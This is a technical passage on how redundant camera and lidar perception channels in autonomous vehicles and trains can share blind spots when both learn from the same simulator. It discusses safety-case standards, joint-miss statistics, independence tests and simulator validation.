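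Cosmos 3 also inherits an encoder from outside NVIDIA's own simulators, which its generator uses to compress video. The encoder comes from another generative model, Wan2.2, and NVIDIA left it unchanged during training. It turns each square of 16 by 16 pixels into one cell, so a distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 48 pixels tall fills about three cells. Two camera channels, one trained on Wan2.2 videos and the other on Cosmos 3 videos, would probably miss some of the same fine detail. The encoder would not affect a lidar channel trained on real scans. The models are openly available, so other developers can adapt them and release the results under new names. Those versions will have the same losses unless the developers replace the encoder.

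### Where real data can correct an artifact

Real recordings come from outside every simulator, so they may correct faults that simulators inherit from a shared ancestor, but they provide far fewer corrections for rare cases. In the CARLA experiment, 400 real frames removed most of the differences between the simulated lidars, but those artifacts affected cars, which are common in the recordings. A developer needs about ten million encounters with pedestrians to collect 100 examples of a situation that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

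Chigot and colleagues measured this limit with runways at night. Their 1,000 real training images all showed daytime, while half of their 10,000 X-Plane images showed night. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images.

| Training data | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic only | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, drawn at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
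| Both, with equal numbers of each at every step | 64.73 | 42.00 |
| The same, with features aligned | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Adding real daytime images to the synthetic ones raised the daytime score by 9.22 points but the night score by only 0.16. The real images apparently corrected errors in detecting runways by day, but those corrections did not help with runways that appear mainly as rows of lights. The synthetic night images were still very valuable, since the night score was only 15.21 without them.

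The last row gives the result for CARE, a training method that might carry the corrections across. CARE penalizes the network for representing real and synthetic runways differently. It raised the night score to 43.75, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in a single run.

A larger share of real data did not help either. When images were drawn at random, about one in eleven was real, and training used each real image about seven times. When half were real, training used each one about 40 times, yet both scores fell slightly. The real images came from only 19 airports and often looked alike, so repeating them added little. The share of night images also fell, from 45% to 25%.

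*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) varies the ratio of synthetic to real images more systematically to find the mixture that gives the highest accuracy. This may be the wrong target for redundant channels, because the ratio that gives each channel its highest accuracy could still leave both with the same errors in rare cases, which hardly affect average accuracy.

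The night result comes from one camera detector. If an infrared channel had learned from the same simulated nights, daytime recordings would probably have improved both channels' daytime scores but left any shared error about runway lights in place. A developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that the real data had corrected the faults learned from simulation.

Real data can also introduce shared errors. Chigot and colleagues labeled their recordings automatically from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, and they warn that poor calibration or clouds can make these labels wrong. Two channels fine-tuned on the same labels would learn the same labeling errors, even if their synthetic data came from unrelated simulators.

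The most direct remedy is to collect real examples of the rare case, but developers need the same examples for testing. Suppose a channel misses the runway in 10% of night images. With 200 test images, the standard error of the measured rate is about 2.1 percentage points. Moving half the images into training raises it to 3 points. If the developer also wants two channels to learn from different recordings, so that they don't share labeling errors, each gets only 50 images.

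## Analysing a shared synthetic source in a safety case

A manufacturer that relies on two channels has to convince an authority that they will rarely fail together. It does this in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. For a camera and lidar pair, the argument will probably include the claim that the lidar channel detects nearly all the pedestrians the camera channel misses. If both channels learned from one simulator, the manufacturer has to show that this claim still holds.

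### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as hardware faults and programming errors. Engineers who rely on parts being independent have to analyze how those parts could fail together, through a dependent failure analysis. They also have to consider whether an error in a software tool could put a fault into the product or hide one, and justify their confidence in the tool accordingly.

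ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel describe the standard's "triggering condition" as a set of inputs on which the probability of an error exceeds some threshold (*A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*). A blind spot closely fits this description.

According to UL Solutions, a certification company, neither standard covers malfunctions specific to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of its requirements. Developers have to analyze their datasets for insufficiencies, find the root causes, determine whether these could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous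 Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this at every stage from collecting the data to maintaining it.

The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also includes a chapter on confidence in the tools that developers use to build AI models. However, according to ISO's summary, the document's scope excludes specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods. Unlike a hand-built simulator, a world model is such a tool, so a team that generates training data with one gets less guidance on how to justify trusting it.

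The United Nations adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules combine a safety case with virtual, track and road tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, likewise require manufacturers to assess the credibility of the virtual tools they use for validation.

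| Document | Explicit requirement | Interpretation for a shared simulator |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analyze dependent failures and justify confidence in software tools | Treat the simulator as a possible cause of dependence and as a tool whose errors can reach the product |
| ISO 21448 | Find conditions that trigger insufficiencies | Look for real scenes that trigger the same insufficiency in both channels |
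| ISO/PAS 8800 | Analyze datasets for insufficiencies and their root causes | Check whether the two channels' datasets have root causes in common |
| UN and EU rules | Show that virtual test tools are credible | Apply similar criteria to simulators that produce training data |

None of the requirements in the middle column names a shared training simulator as a cause of dependence. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading for it, although a detailed clause could still cover it, and Hawkins does not mention it. Applying ISO 26262 to a shared simulator is fairly direct, because a cause of joint failure matters whether it lies in a power supply or in a dataset. Applying the UN and EU rules requires more interpretation, because their credibility criteria concern testing and not training.

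### From shared components to suspected errors

Suppose a team trains a camera channel and a lidar channel on one simulator, then fine-tunes both on road recordings. The team first lists everything used to produce both training sets: 3D models, maps, traffic rules, labeling software and the recordings. It notes the version of each, because a defect may exist in only one release, as several did in CARLA. It then identifies the systematic errors each item could cause and traces them through both training sets.

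| Component | Suspected artifact | In camera data | In lidar data | Real inputs that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian models | Everyone stands upright | yes | yes | Crouching children, people tying a shoe |
| Placement rules | People appear only on sidewalks and crossings | yes | yes | People stepping out between parked cars |
| Label export | Boxes include people hidden behind walls | yes | yes | Empty scenes with walls, where a channel may report people |
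| Lens model | No blur or noise | yes | no | Night images |
| Laser model | Windows are solid | no | yes | Cars with large windows |

The last two artifacts each affect one channel, so they are unlikely to cause joint misses. The first two could, so they need the closest examination.

The placement rules are a realistic concern. Hagn (2024) found in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* that one batch of images in SynPeDS, a synthetic pedestrian dataset, had a strongly biased distribution of pedestrians. A camera network trained with that batch scored lower on real images than one trained without it. Hagn worked only with cameras, but a lidar scan of the same scenes would have contained the same bias.

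The team can compare simulated pedestrians with real ones to find real inputs that would expose an artifact. Hagn recorded factors that affect how hard a pedestrian is to see, including distance, the position and size of the bounding box, the number of visible pixels, how much of the body was hidden, and the contrast with the background. He reduced these factors to two numbers per pedestrian, plotted them, and drew an outline around the synthetic pedestrians. Real pedestrians outside the outline were of a kind missing from the synthetic data.

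This comparison needs no detector, so it can reveal a gap before training begins. A crouching child might stand out because the box around her is low and wide for her distance, but a long coat probably would not because none of the factors describes clothing.

Moustafa and colleagues start from the requirements instead. They divide the conditions in which a system has to work into dimensions such as weather, time of day and distance to a pedestrian. For each combination of conditions o, they require

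P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is the model's score, τ is the lowest acceptable score and 1 − α is the required confidence. For redundant channels, s could be the share of pedestrians that at least one channel detects.

Few teams could test every combination. Hawkins gives a simplified example of a stop-sign detector with six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Moustafa and colleagues propose covering every pair of levels, which takes a few dozen combinations at most, and adding larger groups only where safety depends on them. Where the model fails, they would check whether more training data could help or whether the sensor data is ambiguous. Their paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how many gaps the method would find.

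### Why the simulator's own test scenes are not enough

Teams normally test a network on scenes they kept out of training. If those scenes come from the same simulator, they can't reveal an error that they share with the training data. The error rate on real inputs can be written as

E(real) = E(simulated) + [E(real) − E(simulated)].

Adding scenes to a simulated test makes the measurement of the first term more precise but gives no information about the difference in brackets. If both channels find 99.5% of pedestrians in 100,000 simulated test scenes, the standard error is only about 0.02 percentage points. But if everyone in those scenes stands upright, the result is no evidence of how well the channels detect crouching children. Wrong labels are worse, because a network trained on boxes that are too long scores best on the simulated test when it repeats the mistake.

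Moustafa and colleagues' method has this weakness, because they plan to generate new training samples with the same software that generated the test samples. Suppose the software draws a crouching child as a shrunken adult. Both channels fail the first test, learn from thousands of shrunken adults and pass the second. The team records the gap as closed, but both channels may still miss a real crouching child.

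A test set can share faults with the development data even when different people build it. In Hawkins's example, people who were not involved in development create the verification data, which is good practice. The development data contains artificial fog, rain and glare, and the verification data also contains artificially altered images. If both groups generated fog with the same program, an error in that fog would appear in both sets.

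A simulated test can reveal an artifact if the test scenes don't share it. If the team suspects that the upright models are a problem, it can add crouching models to a copy of the simulator and test both channels there. This check takes little effort, but it can't find an artifact that nobody has thought of, and its result depends on how realistic the new models are.

### Testing both channels and deciding what to claim

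The team therefore needs real inputs, recorded by both sensors at the same moment. Crouching children are rare in ordinary recordings, and nobody should put a child in front of a test car, but the team can place crouching child-sized dummies on a test track. It should also record upright dummies of similar size at the same distances and in the same light. Otherwise, it could blame posture for misses caused by distance or darkness.

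In an invented example, the team records 400 encounters with crouching dummies. The camera channel misses 80 and the lidar channel misses 60. If the channels failed independently, both would miss the dummy in about 12 encounters. Instead, both miss it in 44, so the lidar channel catches only 36 of the camera channel's 80 misses. Joint misses are rare with upright dummies. The two channels therefore share a weakness in detecting crouching dummies, whatever the cause.

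How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Moustafa and colleagues calculate total risk by weighting each input group's risk by the group's frequency, and the team can treat joint misses the same way. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is crouching, and each channel independently misses 0.5% of the others. The results per million pedestrians are as follows.

| Calculation | Joint misses per million |
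|---|---|
| Multiply the two channels' overall miss rates | 27 |
| Separate the two groups, but assume independence within each | 55 |
| Use the measured joint misses for crouching people | 135 |

A safety case based on the first line would understate joint misses by a factor of five. Even 135 per million may be too low, because 44 joint misses in 400 encounters are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, which would mean 165 per million.

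The team can now add real data, which is practical here because it can stage as many recordings as it can afford, including separate ones for the next test. It should use several dummies so that the channels don't just learn to recognize one. If real recordings are too dangerous or expensive to make, the team can train one channel on a different simulator. This helps only if the other simulator contains crouching people or makes a different mistake about them.

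Alternatively, the team can claim less independence. The safety case then uses 165 joint misses per million instead of 27, and the team has to make up the difference another way, such as by lowering the car's speed near schools. This option is always available, and it is the appropriate one for any listed artifact that the team suspects but has not tested.

A list of suspected artifacts will never be complete, so the team should also run both channels on ordinary road recordings and examine every object that both missed. It should add any unexplained cluster of misses, such as people carrying umbrellas, to the list.

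### Finding the cause by retraining

The track test shows that the channels fail together, but not that the simulator is the cause. Crouching people might be hard to detect with either sensor. To find out, the team has to change the training data.

The most specific test is to change one artifact and retrain the network. Hagn did this for a camera network by adding blur, color fringes, noise and realistic exposure to SynPeDS images. He tuned these effects to make the network's results resemble those of a network trained on Cityscapes. The network's score on real Cityscapes images rose by around 7%, so the lack of these effects had harmed it. He tuned and measured on the same dataset, so the gain might be smaller on others.

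For a redundant pair, the team would create models of crouching people and retrain both channels four times: with the new models in neither channel's data, in the camera channel's only, in the lidar channel's only, and in both. If joint misses fall when either channel gets the new models, the original models' upright posture was probably part of the cause. The four results also show whether repairing one channel is enough. If joint misses don't change, the posture may not have been the cause, or the new models may look too unlike real people to help.

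Each version needs several training runs, because results also vary by chance. Hagn trained six networks on Cityscapes from different random starting weights, and all six had almost the same distribution of scores across the test images. This suggests that large changes in this distribution come from the data. But two networks can have the same distribution and still fail on different images, so the experiment doesn't show how much joint misses vary from run to run.

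Replacing one channel's simulator is a broader test because it also covers artifacts that nobody has noticed, but it can't show which artifact caused the joint misses. The new simulator may also make the channel better or worse overall, which complicates the comparison. The result would be clearest if the lidar channel's own misses rose, say from 60 to 70, while joint misses fell from 44 to 20. A weaker lidar channel would by itself have produced more joint misses, so the channels must have become less alike. If joint misses stay the same, the two simulators may share an error that came from a common predecessor.

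Comparing failures on paired real inputs, as in the track test, is still necessary after each change because it is the only one of these tests that directly measures the property claimed in the safety case.

### A statistical test for trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose a different test, which doesn't depend on finding many joint failures, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They designed a camera system for driverless freight trains in which three modules watch the track and the train brakes unless all three agree. Each module has two channels, one with conventional image processing and one with a neural network, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The channels could also be two differently trained networks.

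The group assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Under independence, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%. With two encounters with obstacles or degraded images per day, all three modules fail together at a rate of

(2/24) · 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷.

This margin depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If all six always failed on the same fraction q of encounters, the rate would be at least q/12 per hour. It would exceed the limit once q was above 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about one encounter in 830,000. The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so the group relies on ANSI/UL 4600, which allows for remaining errors from machine learning.

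To check whether the two channels are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues propose mapping the pixels in each image that were essential to each channel's decision. A chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two variables are related, then compares the two channels' maps over many images. If the test indicates dependence, they would retrain the network on different data or change its structure. They don't report having run the test.

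Good channels seldom fail, so most test images provide little evidence about joint failures, but the team can map which pixels each channel used on every image. For two channels trained on one simulator, the maps might show that both rely on the gap between a pedestrian's legs, which a long coat would hide. The team could discover this long before a pedestrian in a long coat appears. To compare a camera with a lidar, the team would first have to project the lidar points into the camera image.

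However, the group's assumption that independent maps imply independent misses is doubtful. A camera channel could rely on a person's head and a lidar channel on the legs, and both could miss a crouching child, whose head is low and whose legs are folded. The test may also make the opposite error and report dependence between two good detectors simply because both use the obstacle's pixels, as they should. The maps are probably more useful for finding suspicious cues than for proving independence.

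The team can also apply the chi-squared test to the misses themselves. For N independent test cases, the test value is then

χ² = N · ρ²,

and a value above 3.84 indicates dependence at the usual 5% level. In the track test, ρ is about 0.56, so χ² is about 125 and the dependence is obvious. But suppose that each channel misses 20% of 300 inputs and ρ is 0.1. Both channels then miss 5.6% of the inputs instead of 4%, yet χ² is only 3.0. The channels would pass the test although they fail together 40% more often than independent ones. Passing therefore doesn't prove independence, which takes far more data, as Gottschalk and colleagues calculated.

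### Is validating the simulator enough?

This work would be easier if the manufacturer could validate the simulator once for its intended use and then rely on it. Supporters of this approach point out that no simulator is perfect and that most simulator errors don't affect safety. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian 200 meters away from a slow car. It doesn't matter whether the simulator draws the pedestrian's outline correctly, because the car doesn't need to detect them yet.

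They therefore define a synthetic image as having safety-aware fidelity if a detector makes the same safety-relevant mistakes on it as on a real image of the same scene. If the detector misses a nearby car in the real image, it should also miss that car in the synthetic one. Similar pixels are neither necessary nor sufficient, because a network can react differently to two images that look the same to a person.

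To test this, the researchers took 90 real KITTI images and made synthetic versions of each, including a set restyled to look like CARLA. They counted the large, and therefore probably nearby, objects that a detector found in only one version of an image. To minimize this count, they then tried values from 0.8 to 1.2 for the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. The table shows the results for the CARLA-style images.

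| Detector | Best contrast, brightness, sharpness | Mismatches | Worst contrast, brightness, sharpness | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 105 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 | 123 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 215 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 244 |
| SSD300 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 105 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 130 |

The best settings differed between detectors. High contrast was part of the best setting for FCOS and of the worst for SSD300. So a simulator that a team has validated for one network may be less suitable for another, even when both use camera images. Validating it for the camera channel would be even weaker evidence that it suits the lidar channel.

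The experiment is small, and the researchers chose and scored the settings on the same 90 images. They acknowledge that they only assume the results carry over to new scenes. The CARLA-style images were restyled photographs, so the cars and people in them had real shapes and positions. The test therefore measured errors in appearance but not missing postures or wrong placement, the errors most likely to reach both channels.

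Critics can also object that validating a simulator for testing does not validate it for training. A trained detector may make much the same mistakes in simulation as on real data, but a new detector trained in that simulator may still learn to rely on a false cue, such as the simulated lidar intensity in the CARLA experiment.

For redundant channels, validation also has to include joint misses, because a simulator can reproduce each channel's miss rate without reproducing how often both channels miss the same pedestrian. In a hypothetical set of 100 scenes, the camera and lidar channels each miss 10 pedestrians, both in the simulator and in reality, but they share one of those misses in the simulator and eight in reality. Comparing the same scenes one by one would reveal the difference, because it checks whether each channel makes the same mistakes in both versions of a scene. Such a comparison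 is difficult with some generators. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao could not precisely control the number and position of cars in images from DALL-E 3, an image generator, so they compared miss rates instead.

Validating the synthetic source for its intended use can be enough if the manufacturer defines that use as training both channels of a redundant pair, and compares the objects both channels miss with real recordings of the same scenes. The manufacturer can do this for pedestrians crossing a street in daylight and, using dummies, for crouching children. It has almost no real data to compare for an elephant on the road, so the safety case should not count the two channels as independent in that case.
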